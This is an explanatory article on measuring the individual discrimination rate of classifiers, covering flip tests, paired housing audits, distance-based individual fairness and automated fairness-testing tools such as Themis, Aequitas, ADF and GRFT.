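# The Individual Discrimination Rate: How Often Similar People Get Different Decisions from a Classifier

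## What the individual discrimination rate measures

The individual discrimination rate is the share of cases in which a classifier gives different decisions to two people who are alike in every respect that should matter. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. When fairness is at issue, the input usually describes a person and the category is a decision about that person, such as whether to grant a loan or invite a candidate to interview. Some authors call the same quantity the causal discrimination score or the flip rate.

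### Two questions about one classifier

Most such classifiers receive a person as a list of attribute values. The widely used German Credit Dataset, for example, describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 attributes each. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) follow one applicant, whom they call Alice. She is a 22-year-old married woman, a skilled employee who has been in her job for four years, and she wants to borrow 1,567 Deutschmarks for twelve months to buy a television. Their classifier gave her an 88% probability of good credit and so labelled her a good risk.

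If Alice's sex should make no difference to that label, sex is the protected attribute, and all her other attributes together form her profile. The tester, not the software, has to name the attributes that should be irrelevant, because some differences should affect the output. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), for example, point out in *Fairness Testing* that a program for recognising pictures of cats should discriminate between cats and dogs.

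A tester can check a classifier for sex discrimination in two ways. They can change only the sex on an applicant's record and see whether the label changes, or they can compare how often men and women receive the good label. Verma and Rubin ran both tests on a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted attributes and turns the sum into a probability. They compared married or divorced men with married or divorced women because the dataset contains no single women. The men had a 0.81 probability of a good label and the women 0.75. This difference of six percentage points is the group disparity, the gap between groups in the share of favourable decisions. Verma and Rubin then copied each test applicant, switched the copy's sex, and ran it through the classifier. The label changed for 8.8% of applicants, which is an individual discrimination rate.

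Neither number can replace the other. The six-point gap mixes the classifier's use of sex with every other difference between the men and women who applied, and the men in this dataset more often had good credit on record. When Verma and Rubin controlled for credit amount, credit history, employment and age, the gap reversed, with 0.46 for men and 0.49 for women. The 8.8% excludes those other differences because the test compares each applicant with a copy who differs only in sex, but it doesn't show how many of the changes favoured men.

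### The principle and its simplest test

The rate is based on the idea that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) stated this idea in the form most later work cites, in *Fairness Through Awareness*. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it with Aristotle's "justice as consistency".

Dwork and colleagues were reacting to a weakness of group comparisons, which can miss deliberate discrimination. A company could invite equal shares of two groups to interview but deliberately pick unqualified people from one of them, then use their poor results to justify excluding that group later. Galhotra and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a lender approves a random 30% of "purple" applicants and the 30% of "green" applicants with the most savings. The group disparity is zero, but if savings are distributed the same way in both groups, a tester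 who submitted every profile once as purple and once as green would expect the two decisions to differ for 42% of profiles (0.3 × 0.7 for those approved only as green, plus 0.7 × 0.3 for those approved only as purple).

Applying the principle requires deciding who is similar to whom. Dwork and colleagues assume a measure of distance between people for the task at hand, and require that the classifier's treatment of two people differ by no more than the distance between them. They expect a regulator to impose the measure or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available is among the hardest parts of their framework.

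The simplest test avoids most of this difficulty by counting two inputs as similar only when they have the same profile but different values of the protected attribute. The tester takes an input, changes only the protected attribute and compares the two decisions. If the decisions differ, the two inputs form a discriminatory pair, and each is a discriminatory input. Verma and Rubin show that the general condition reduces to this test when the distance between people is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for all others. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes the distance-based condition as a generalisation of the test.

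Testers mostly use the simple version. In *Fairness Testing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 100 papers, and most of the methods they list for generating test inputs rely on it, under the name "causal fairness". They also note that this test ignores any connection between the protected attribute and the rest of the profile. A woman's job history might have been different had she been a man, and changing one field in her record does not account for that.

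### Why the test needs no correct answer

Software testers call the source of the right answer an oracle. To test a calculator, a tester needs to know the true sum. To test a loan classifier the same way, a tester would need to know whether each applicant would repay. Nobody knows this at the time of the decision, and nobody ever learns it about the applicants the bank refuses.

A tester can check for individual discrimination without knowing the correct decision for any applicant. The tester changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the decision stays the same, for example whether "Alice, female" and "Alice, male" get the same reply to a loan application. Galhotra and colleagues write that "the equivalence of the output for the two inputs is itself the oracle", where an oracle is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. A program can therefore produce the inputs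 and check the results without human labels, even for invented applicants.

Several other fairness measures require recorded outcomes as well as the classifier's decisions. For example, Verma and Rubin found that their classifier gave a good label to 70% of the men and 55% of the women whose recorded credit was bad. Group disparity, like the individual discrimination rate, can be computed from the decisions alone.

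A low rate is not evidence that the decisions are good, because the test does not compare them with the true outcomes. A classifier that refuses everybody or approves everybody has a rate of zero. Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier can also always meet their broader condition by treating everyone identically. Alongside that condition, they aim to keep the classifier useful to whoever runs it.

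### One hundred loan profiles

In a hypothetical test, a tester submits each of 100 loan profiles to a classifier twice, once marked as group A and once as group B, with nothing else changed. The classifier approves 50 profiles both times and refuses 30 both times. It approves 12 only when they are marked A, and 8 only when they are marked B.

| | Approved as B | Refused as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
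| Approved as A | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Refused as A | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The decision depends on the group mark for 12 + 8 = 20 of the 100 profiles, so the individual discrimination rate is 20%. Counting inputs instead of pairs gives the same rate (40 of 200), since each discriminatory pair here contributes exactly two discriminatory inputs.

The approval rate is 62% for A and 58% for B, a group disparity of 4 points, but one profile in five gets a different decision depending on the group mark. The individual discrimination rate adds the 12% of profiles approved only as A to the 8% approved only as B, while the group disparity subtracts one from the other. A bank that looked only at the disparity might therefore conclude that its classifier is close to even-handed.

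Both groups in the example contain the same 100 profiles, so the entire 4-point gap comes from the group mark. Among real applicants, the profiles usually differ between groups, as they did in the German data, and the gap then reflects both the profiles and the group mark.

### From housing audits to software

Investigators ran this experiment on people decades before anyone ran it on programs. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace fair housing audits to a civil rights committee in East Manhattan, which tested 27 property firms in 1953 and 1954. A Black person or couple asked a broker for a certain type of apartment, and a white tester then went to the same office with the same request. The committee found discrimination in 22 of the 27 cases.

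The US housing department began using the method nationally in 1977, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, describe that survey and the later extension of paired testing to hiring. Freiberg and Squires report that it has also been used in mortgage lending, home insurance, restaurants, hotels and taxis. Regulators still test employers less often. Bloomberg Law's *Test Used to Ensure Fair Housing Also Can Combat Hiring Bias* covers a report urging workplace agencies to adopt what it calls an "underutilized" method.

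Audit researchers report a gross measure, which is the share of tests that favoured the white tester, and a net measure, which subtracts the share that favoured the minority tester. In the 2012 national study reviewed by Oh and Yinger, agents favoured the white renter over an equally qualified Black renter in 28.4% of inquiries and the Black renter in 19.6%, so the net measure was 8.8 points. In the loan example, with B as the disadvantaged group, the gross measure would be 12% and the net measure 4 points. The individual discrimination rate counts differences in both directions, and the corresponding figure for the 2012 renters is 48%.

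Most audit researchers prefer the net measure because two testers may be treated differently by chance. Another customer may take the apartment between the two visits, or an agent may be in a hurry at the end of the day. The 2000 national study sent three testers, two of them of the same race, in two metropolitan areas to measure how often treatment differs for reasons other than race. According to Turner and James, the results suggested that most, if not all, of the treatment that favoured minority testers was random.

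That argument weakens when the subject is a program that always returns the same output for the same input. No time passes between the visits and no agent gets tired. Of the 100 loan profiles, the 8 approved only as B are not noise to subtract; for each of them the group mark changed the decision. (Some systems, language models among them, can answer the same input differently on different runs, and there the auditors' worry returns.)

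In 2017, Galhotra and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst applied the audit to software with a tool called Themis. It estimates the causal discrimination score, which is the fraction of all possible inputs for which some other input differs only in the chosen attributes and receives a different output. They call the score causal because the tester intervenes, changing only those attributes and holding the rest fixed. Themis also computes a group discrimination score, so it addresses both of the questions asked about Alice.

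Audits and flip tests miss the same kind of disparity. Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, explains that paired testing cannot reveal a policy that a firm applies uniformly but that disadvantages a minority without business need. Galhotra and colleagues give a software example in which a loan program considers only income and savings, and older applicants tend to have more of both. The program approves older people more often, yet changing an applicant's age never changes the decision. Income and savings are proxies here, meaning unprotected attributes that carry information about a protected one.

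A classifier that never receives a person's sex must give the same answer to two inputs that differ only in sex, however many proxies for sex it uses. Verma and Rubin retrained their credit classifier without any features derived from sex, repeated the flip test and found no changed labels. They took this as a sign that no other feature served as a proxy for sex, but the result would have been the same if one had.

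### Three choices that fix the number

A classifier's individual discrimination rate depends on three choices the tester makes, so the same classifier can have different rates.

- What counts as similar. Verma and Rubin's 8.8% came from changing sex alone. They also tested the same classifier on age, allowing the predicted probability to shift in proportion to the age difference. No applicant broke that rule at a difference of five years, and 6.7% did at twenty-five.
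- Where the pairs come from. The tester can invent profiles, copy real records or look for real people who resemble each other. Galhotra and colleagues note that a bank may care only about applications like those of its own customers. If the 20 profiles that flip in the loan example describe just 5% of a bank's actual applicants, the rate is 20% over the profiles and 5% over the applicants. Housing audits had the same problem. The 1989 national study sampled newspaper advertisements, and Ross cautions that these may not have represented the homes on offer.
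- How the tester estimates the share. Nobody can run every possible input through a program of any size, so a published rate is normally an estimate from a sample. If the 100 loan profiles were a random draw from a much larger set, the 95% margin of error around the 20% would be about 8 points either way. The sample also has to be a fair one. Many newer tools search deliberately for discriminatory pairs, and the share of hits among the inputs they generate measures how well the search works, which can be far from how often the classifier discriminates.

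## How similar inputs and different decisions are defined

A tester must first define which inputs count as similar and which outputs count as different. Researchers use three main definitions of similarity. The strictest compares only people with identical profiles, and the loosest compares everyone with everyone else.

### Identical profiles

The strictest definition is the one behind the flip test. If x stands for a profile, z for the value of the protected attribute and f(x, z) for the classifier's decision, the inputs (x, z) and (x, z′) form a discriminatory pair when

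z ≠ z′ and f(x, z) ≠ f(x, z′).

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) gives an example with a small neural network that takes two numbers, the first being the protected attribute. The inputs [0, 5] and [6, 5] differ only in that attribute, but the network gives them different outputs, so they form a discriminatory pair. Both inputs must also be valid, meaning they obey the constraints of the data.

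The symbol z can cover several protected attributes. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, compare any two inputs that differ in at least one protected attribute and agree on all unprotected attributes. If sex and race are both protected, a Black woman is compared with a white woman, a Black man and a white man who share her profile. Galhotra and colleagues proved that protecting an additional attribute can never lower their causal discrimination score, because any pair of inputs that already received different decisions still counts. For the same classifier, a rate for sex and race together will usually be higher than a rate for sex alone.

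### Nearly identical profiles

Li and colleagues consider the strict definition too narrow when two profiles differ only in some immaterial way. Their second definition, ε-fairness, lets every unprotected attribute vary by up to a tolerance ε:

|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every unprotected attribute i.

The protected attribute must still differ, and the decisions must still agree. Setting the tolerance ε to zero gives the strict definition. In the German credit data, a tolerance of 50 marks would make Alice, who asks for 1,567 marks, similar to a man who asks for 1,600 and matches her in everything else. A difference of 50 marks is small but a difference of 50 years is large, so the tolerance has to be set separately for each attribute or applied to rescaled values. Li and colleagues vary only numerical attributes, because a small change to a category such as occupation often makes no sense.

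When ε is above zero, an input can have infinitely many similar inputs, so they cannot all be tested. Li and colleagues avoid this testing for one type of classifier, k-nearest neighbours, which gives each person the most common label among the most similar past cases. Their method calculates the smallest and largest possible distance between each past case and any input within the tolerance. It returns "certified" if the decision provably cannot change and "unknown" otherwise. An "unknown" input may still get the same decision as every similar input, so the share of inputs without a certificate is an upper limit on the individual discrimination rate.

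The tolerance also makes a discriminatory pair harder to interpret. If a bank ignores sex and refuses every loan above 1,600 marks, a tolerance of 50 marks makes a woman who asks for 1,580 and a man who asks for 1,620 a discriminatory pair, although the loan amount alone explains the different decisions. The flip test would give this bank a rate of zero. A tester can see how much of an ε-rate comes from such cutoffs by also comparing people of the same sex whose profiles differ by the same small amounts.

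### Distances between people

Dwork and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a sliding one. Their condition applies to any two people a and b:

D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b).

Here d(a, b) is the distance between persons a and b for the task at hand. M(a) is the set of probabilities with which the classifier gives person a each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. The requirement that D(M(a), M(b)) be no greater than d(a, b) is a Lipschitz condition.

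Dwork and colleagues offer two choices for D. One is the statistical distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is the gap between the two approval probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, approval probabilities of 70% and 62% satisfy the condition, while 70% and 55% violate it. The other is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any one outcome. The two measures can rank cases differently. Approval probabilities of 2% and 1% are only 0.01 apart by statistical distance, but 0.69 apart by the ratio measure, because one probability is twice the other.

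If a classifier always returns the same label for the same input, the statistical distance between two decisions is either 0 or 1, so the condition requires identical decisions for any two people less than 1 apart. A lender with a fixed credit-score cutoff therefore breaks the condition for applicants one point above and one point below the cutoff. Dwork and colleagues instead use randomised classifiers, whose approval probability can rise gradually with the score.

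Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, multiply the right-hand side by a constant L, which sets how much treatment may differ per unit of distance. They also note that two people can be close under d and still differ greatly in their protected attributes. The condition therefore protects people across groups, but it equalises the groups' approval rates only if the groups as a whole lie close together under d.

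A classifier either meets the Lipschitz condition or breaks it. A tester can turn this into a rate by calculating the share of tested pairs that break the condition. That share depends on both the classifier and the distance metric d.

### Who supplies the distance

Dwork and colleagues argue that institutions already use such distances, for example when lenders rely on credit scores or colleges combine test scores with grades. They suggest that machine learning could partly automate building a distance between members of the same group, but they expect a distance between people from different groups to require human insight and knowledge of the field. This is a serious gap for anyone measuring discrimination, because comparisons across groups matter most.

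Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for a task-specific distance had prevented the use of individual fairness in practice. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still described this need as the bottleneck. Researchers often use a convenient distance instead. For instance, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes that choosing a distance requires deep domain knowledge, then adopts straight-line (Euclidean) distance between attribute values "for simplicity".

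Most attempts to do better ask people to judge similarity. They then fit a Mahalanobis distance, a generalisation of straight-line distance in which a table of weights sets how much each attribute, and each combination of attributes, contributes. The attempts differ mainly in the question they put to people:

- Ilvento relies on an arbiter who knows the field and is free of explicit biases. The arbiter mostly says which of two people is closer to a third, and occasionally states a distance as a number.
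- Olson and colleagues ask only whether person i is more similar to j or to k. Ilvento's method needs perfect answers to such questions, whereas theirs assumes that experts make mistakes, and make them more often when the two distances are nearly equal. They prove that the estimate approaches the true distance as the number of people grows, provided that one true distance lies behind all the answers.
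- *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) drops the numerical distance. Experts say which people are equally deserving, and their answers form a graph with a link between each such pair. The paper treats these judgments as subjective and noisy, and needs them only for a sample of people.
- Other methods require only someone who can recognise an unfair decision, as *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) points out.

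Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, used people's judgments to measure similarity between defendants in Broward County, Florida. The defendants had been scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending to help judges decide on bail. Twenty Americans who reported having served on a jury each rated the same 200 defendants for their risk of reoffending and said whether they would grant bail. The researchers treated equal ratings as a sign that defendants were similar and fitted distance measures to the ratings.

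The jurors applied different standards. On average they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one juror granted it to 76.5% of them and others to none. The fitted distances predicted the ratings of new defendants only slightly better than straight-line distance did, but they were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was closer to a third. When the researchers repeated that comparison with COMPAS's scores, the best fitted distance made 2 to 5 percentage points fewer errors than straight-line distance, which made 31% to 40%. That gain is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The method also assumes that the ratings express the jurors' idea of fairness, so any prejudice in the ratings carries over into the distance.

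### When two decisions count as different

For a plain label the definition is simple: the decisions differ if the labels differ. Many classifiers, however, compute a score between 0 and 1 and derive the label from a cutoff. A tester can then compare the scores and count a difference only if it exceeds a tolerance τ:

|s(a) − s(b)| > τ.

Many papers also write ε for the tolerance on scores, though it applies to the output and not to the profile. Comparing labels and comparing scores can each find a difference that the other misses. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give different labels but count as the same score, while 0.55 and 0.95 give the same label but count as different scores.

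The tolerance is another value judgment, and Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, tried to obtain it from the public. Annotators first judged which pairs of COMPAS defendants were similar. Then thirty Black and thirty white Americans each saw 200 pairs of similar defendants with each defendant's risk score, and said whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. The median respondent accepted a gap of 0.039 about half the time in the Black panel, and a gap of 0.063 about half the time in the white panel. Agreement within each panel was only moderate, and Shah cautions that the medians do not establish a real difference between the two populations.

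Shah applies a fixed tolerance to all pairs within a certain distance, whereas a Lipschitz condition would let the permitted gap in scores grow in proportion to the distance. A fixed tolerance matches the question that respondents answered, but it creates an abrupt cutoff. A classifier that gives two people scores of 0 and 1 seriously violates the rule if they are just inside the distance limit, but doesn't violate it at all if they are just outside. Shah's rules also cover only pairs within one community, so they would accept a score of 0 for everybody in one community and 1 for everybody in another.

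A model can easily satisfy a score tolerance without any change in its decisions. Shah squeezed all of a model's scores towards 0.5, so that a score of 0.9 became 0.54 and a score of 0.3 became 0.48. The share of sampled pairs in violation fell from 22.1% to zero. Every decision at the 0.5 cutoff stayed the same, as did the accuracy of 68.1%, so a rate based on labels would not have improved. The scores, however, became much less useful as probabilities. Reports of score-based rates therefore need to include a measure of how informative the scores still are.

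When outputs can take more than two values, someone who knows the business has to decide when two outputs differ enough to matter. Galhotra and colleagues use the example of the travel site Orbitz, whose software led Apple users to higher-priced hotels, so the outputs to compare are lists of hotels. They propose a function δ that assigns each pair of outputs a number from 0 (the same) to 1. A tester can apply a threshold to δ and count violations, or add up the values of δ so that large differences weigh more.

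Many testers instead reduce the output to a yes-or-no result. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which tests software that ranks job applicants, a flip occurs when a changed application enters or leaves the top K places. With a shortlist of ten, a drop from 10th to 11th place is a flip, but a drop from 11th to 40th is not. The paper also reports the average change in rank, which includes movement outside the shortlist. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of AI agents that make clinical decisions, counts flips only on six yes-or-no outcomes, such as admission and referral to a specialist.

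### Counting inputs or counting pairs

Counting inputs and counting pairs give the same rate when the attribute has two values, like the group mark on the 100 loan profiles, but the two rates can differ greatly when it has three or more.

Themis, the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, counts the inputs whose decision changes when the protected attribute changes. For each random input, it tries the other values of the attribute one at a time and stops as soon as one changes the decision. Other testers compare every pair of values and report the share of pairs that get different decisions.

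Suppose race has five recorded values, and a classifier approves a certain profile for four of them and refuses it for the fifth. Each of the five inputs gets a different decision from at least one other, so the per-input count is 5 of 5, or 100%. The five inputs form ten pairs, and only the four pairs that include the refused input have different decisions, so the per-pair count is 4 of 10, or 40%.

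The gap grows with the number of values. The table shows the counts for a profile where exactly one value gets a different decision.

| Values of the protected attribute | Discriminatory inputs | Discriminatory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 3 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 10 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |

Some testers compare each group only with a reference group, as *Instability Floors* does with a reference condition. In the five-value example, decisions then differ in 1 of 4 comparisons if the refused value is not the reference, and in all 4 if it is.

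Neither count allows a fair comparison between attributes with different numbers of values. If switching a two-valued attribute changes a classifier's decision on 5% of profiles, both counts give 5%. Now suppose the attribute has five values, and switching from the first value to any one of the other four changes the decision on 5% of profiles, independently of the other switches. At least one switch then changes the decision on 18.5% of profiles (1 − 0.95⁴), which is the per-input rate. The per-pair rate is 7.7%. Both rates are higher than before, even though each switch from the first value still changes the decision on only 5% of profiles.

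A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of values and the counting rule. The per-input count measures how many people could have received a different decision if they belonged to another group, while the per-pair count measures how often two particular groups are treated differently. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents built on language models, uses the pairwise form as its main measure and checks whether all groups receive the same decision as a secondary measure. When a system's answers vary at random, the secondary measure picks up more noise with each added group.

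### Discrimination clusters

Both counts treat a profile with two slightly different scores in the same way as a profile whose score swings across the whole range. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, add a measure of severity. They take one profile, run it with every combination of protected values, and sort the resulting scores into bands 0.05 wide. The number of bands that contain at least one score is k. In symbols, a classifier is k-discriminant if some profile x satisfies

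C(F(x, z₁), …, F(x, z_K)) = k,

where F gives the score, K is the number of protected combinations and C counts the occupied bands. An ordinary discriminatory pair corresponds to k = 2. Since 20 bands of this width fill the range from 0 to 1, k cannot exceed 20.

The HyFair tool first uses a mathematical solver either to prove that no discriminatory pair exists or to find one. If it finds one, it searches randomly from there for profiles with higher k. For one neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, four-hour searches found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs, of which only about four reached the maximum k of 19 bands. A developer who can't examine thousands of cases by hand could use k to decide which to examine first.

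The number of discriminatory inputs and the highest k can also move in opposite directions. Akash and colleagues retrained their networks on the discriminatory cases they had found. In a network that predicts whether a bank's client will subscribe to a service, retraining cut the number of discriminatory inputs that the search found from 1,608 to 264, but the highest k rose from 6 to 9. Adding filters to the original networks to block the kinds of input most prone to high k lowered the highest k more reliably.

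The measure also has limitations. A profile that scores 0.1 for half the groups and 0.9 for the other half has a k of only 2, while one whose scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 has a k of about 4, although the first is plainly worse for the people affected. The bands have fixed edges, so scores of 0.499 and 0.501 fall into different bands. The value of k does not show which groups receive the low scores, so a tester has to look them up separately.

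## Pairs made from synthetic inputs: random draws and directed search

A tester without access to real applicants can still run the flip test, because a program can invent the applicants. The simplest programs draw them at random from the input space, which is every combination of attribute values that the classifier accepts. Others search for applicants whose decisions change when the protected attribute changes. Searches find far more discriminatory pairs, but only random draws give an estimate of the individual discrimination rate.

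### Random draws with Themis

Themis, the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, needs a copy of the program under test and a schema, which lists the attributes and the valid values of each. The attributes must be categories, so a tester first sorts numbers such as income into bands. Suppose a loan program receives an applicant's race (green or purple), age (under or over 40), one of five income bands and one of five savings bands. The schema then allows 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 inputs. With race as the protected attribute, Themis works as follows:

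1. It picks a random value for every attribute, for example a green applicant under 40 in the third income band and the second savings band.
2. It runs the loan program on this input and stores the decision.
3. It changes the race to purple, keeps everything else and runs the program again.
4. If the decision changes, it adds one to a counter.
5. It draws new inputs until the margin of error is small enough, then divides the counter by the number of draws.

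A tester could run all 100 inputs of this small schema, but real schemas are much larger. In *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, Du and Chen (2025) count 4.81 billion possible inputs for one version of a widely used US census dataset. Themis gives every combination the same chance of selection, so it estimates the rate over the input space, where an unusual applicant counts as much as a typical one.

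### Sets of protected attributes

A tester may not know beforehand which attributes, alone or in combination, influence a classifier's decisions. Themis can therefore search for every set of attributes whose causal discrimination score reaches a chosen threshold. The number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of attributes, and 13 attributes form 8,191 sets.

Themis can skip many of these sets because protecting another attribute never lowers the score. For example, when age is protected as well as race, Themis still compares the green applicant under 40 with the purple applicant under 40.

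Themis tests single attributes first, then larger sets. If race alone reaches the threshold, each of the 4,095 larger sets that contain race must reach it too, so Themis skips them. Galhotra and colleagues found that, on programs that predict income or credit risk and with a threshold of 75%, skipping these sets reduced the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average. The factor ranged from 1.2 to 735, and a few very large values pull the average up. The geometric mean, which extreme values affect less, was 26.

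The 735-fold reduction in tests, from 205,000 to 279, came from a standard classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Themis needed so few tests because small sets of attributes already exceeded the threshold. Country and race together scored 98.1%, while race alone scored 0.05%. The paper gives no figure for country alone, so it is unclear how much of the 98.1% comes from the combination. Its abstract attributes the 98% to techniques for removing discrimination, but this classifier had no fairness constraint.

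Such a high score is easier to reach with Themis's per-input count, which rises with the number of values. The census data contain about 40 countries and five races, so each input has about 199 alternatives. If each alternative changed the decision for only 2% of profiles, independently of the others, about 98% of inputs would count (1 − 0.98¹⁹⁹). The 98.1% score therefore doesn't mean that the classifier usually treats two particular groups differently.

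Testing sets of attributes can also reveal effects that tests of single attributes miss. A decision tree that its designers had tried to make fair with respect to sex scored 11.2% for sex, 36.6% for race and 52.5% for the two together. The separate scores add up to only 47.8%, so the decision for at least 4.7% of inputs seems to change only when sex and race change together. That difference is slightly smaller than the experiment's five-point margin of error, so it is suggestive at most. The score for sex, race and marital status together was 77.2%.

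### Why random draws miss small regions

Random draws find discriminatory inputs only as often as they occur. If 1% of the input space is discriminatory, 100 draws have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 459 draws have a 99% chance. If the share is 0.1%, 1,000 draws have a 37% chance of finding none.

The discriminatory inputs of a classifier often lie close together. If a lender's software adds two points to every man's score and approves applicants with 600 points or more, sex changes the decision only for people whose other attributes give them 598 or 599 points. These people form a thin band along the decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal, and most random draws fall outside this band.

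This matters mainly to a developer who wants thousands of examples to study or use in training. A tester who wants to know the rate can still measure a small one correctly with a large enough sample. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, tried random draws on a support vector machine, a type of classifier that separates two categories with the widest possible margin. Only 0.18% of the draws were discriminatory, so a developer would need about 5.6 million draws to collect 10,000 examples.

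### The two-phase search: Aequitas and ADF

Udeshi and colleagues built a search program called Aequitas to find such examples faster. It works in two phases, which most later programs have kept. In the global phase, Aequitas draws inputs at random, runs each one under every value of the protected attribute, and keeps the discriminatory ones as seeds. In the local phase, it starts from a seed, moves one unprotected attribute up or down by one unit, tests the new input in the same way, and then takes another step from there.

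The local phase works because most classifiers give similar outputs for similar inputs. If changing an applicant's sex changes the decision at an income of 30,000, it will probably do so at 30,001 as well.

Aequitas has three versions, which choose their steps differently. The first picks both the attribute and the direction at random. The second adjusts the odds of moving up or down according to which direction has led to discriminatory inputs. The third also becomes slightly more likely to pick an attribute each time changing it produces a discriminatory input. Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers that predict income from census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The share of generated inputs that were discriminatory was up to 20 times as high with the third version as with random draws.

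Aequitas applies the same learned odds to every input, although an attribute that matters for one applicant may not matter for another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first published ADF, a program for neural networks, in 2020, and describe it in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021). ADF uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if each input value alone rose slightly. The gradient can be calculated for each input with little computation.

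Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network. It has three input values, x₀, x₁ and x₂, of which x₂ is the protected attribute and can be 0 or 1. The search starts at [0, 1, 0] and first checks whether the decision changes when x₂ becomes 1. If it doesn't, ADF works out which unprotected value to move. The value x₀ affects the output y₀ along two paths through the network. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results gives the gradient:

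0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45.

This is positive and larger than the gradient for x₁, so ADF raises x₀ by one and repeats the check at [1, 1, 0]. In a network this simple, the step shifts the outputs for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 by the same amount. The pair becomes discriminatory once the decision boundary lies between the two outputs.

On a real network, ADF calculates the gradient for both members of the pair and moves only the attributes that push both outputs in the same direction. One example starts from a census record of a man who works 40 hours a week and has no recorded country. Changing his sex does not change the network's label. A single global step changes five attributes, including his hours (from 40 to 41) and his country (from the code for "missing" to the last code on the list), and the label then depends on his sex. The local phase instead uses the gradient to favour attributes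 with little influence, so that the two decisions stay different. It moves the hours back to 40, and the new input is also discriminatory.

The example also shows a weakness of these steps. Moving a country code up or down by one has no real-world meaning because the order of the codes is arbitrary.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues on neural networks for three datasets, ADF found about 25 times as many distinct discriminatory inputs as Aequitas. Later programs refined the use of gradients. For example, EIDIG adds momentum to the global phase, and NeuronFair calculates gradients only for the neurons that contribute most to the bias.

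### More seeds or more steps

Most of these programs concentrate on the local phase. They typically take up to ten global steps to turn a starting record into one seed, then 1,000 local steps around it. In *Dissecting Global Search* (2025), Quan, Li and colleagues tested whether this is a good use of computing time by giving three programs a fixed total of 100,000 local steps and dividing it in four ways.

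| Seeds × local steps per seed | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 |
| 200 × 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 |
| 400 × 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 |
| 500 × 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 |

The table shows the number of discriminatory inputs found. Each program found more with every increase in the number of seeds, and between 56% and 61% more with 500 seeds than with 100. This is probably because a long walk keeps returning to the area around one seed, while a new seed starts the search in a new area. The comparison leaves out the effort of finding the seeds, which Quan and colleagues consider small.

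Their own program, GRFT, therefore puts more effort into finding seeds. It divides the training data into four clusters and takes 1,000 records from them, so that the starting records differ from one another. For each record, it creates 100 variants and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best ones. A variant's score is the difference in the classifier's output probability when only the protected attribute changes. For example, an applicant with an approval probability of 0.60 as a woman and 0.75 as a man is approved both times at a cutoff of 0.5. This applicant is a promising candidate because another small change could push only the woman's probability below the cutoff.

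GRFT stops improving a record's variants as soon as at least one is discriminatory, and it often finds several seeds per record. Its local phase is a plain random walk that returns to the previous input whenever a step leaves the discriminatory region. GRFT needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas ADF needs access to the network's weights.

Quan and colleagues compared the programs on neural networks for five datasets, using 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes. GRFT found an average of 358,843 discriminatory inputs in 68 seconds. EIDIG had the next-highest average, 145,420, and took more than three hours. Quan and colleagues state that GRFT found the most inputs in every case, but their results show this for 14 of the 16 combinations. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, with age as the protected attribute, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all found more than GRFT.

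### Guiding the search with causes

The programs described so far treat the protected attribute as separate from the rest of the profile, and most of them initially give every other attribute equal priority for changes. Du and Chen noticed that some attributes interact much more strongly than others with a protected one. In a network that predicts income from census data, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status but hardly with education. Their method, published in October 2025, uses such interactions to guide an existing search program.

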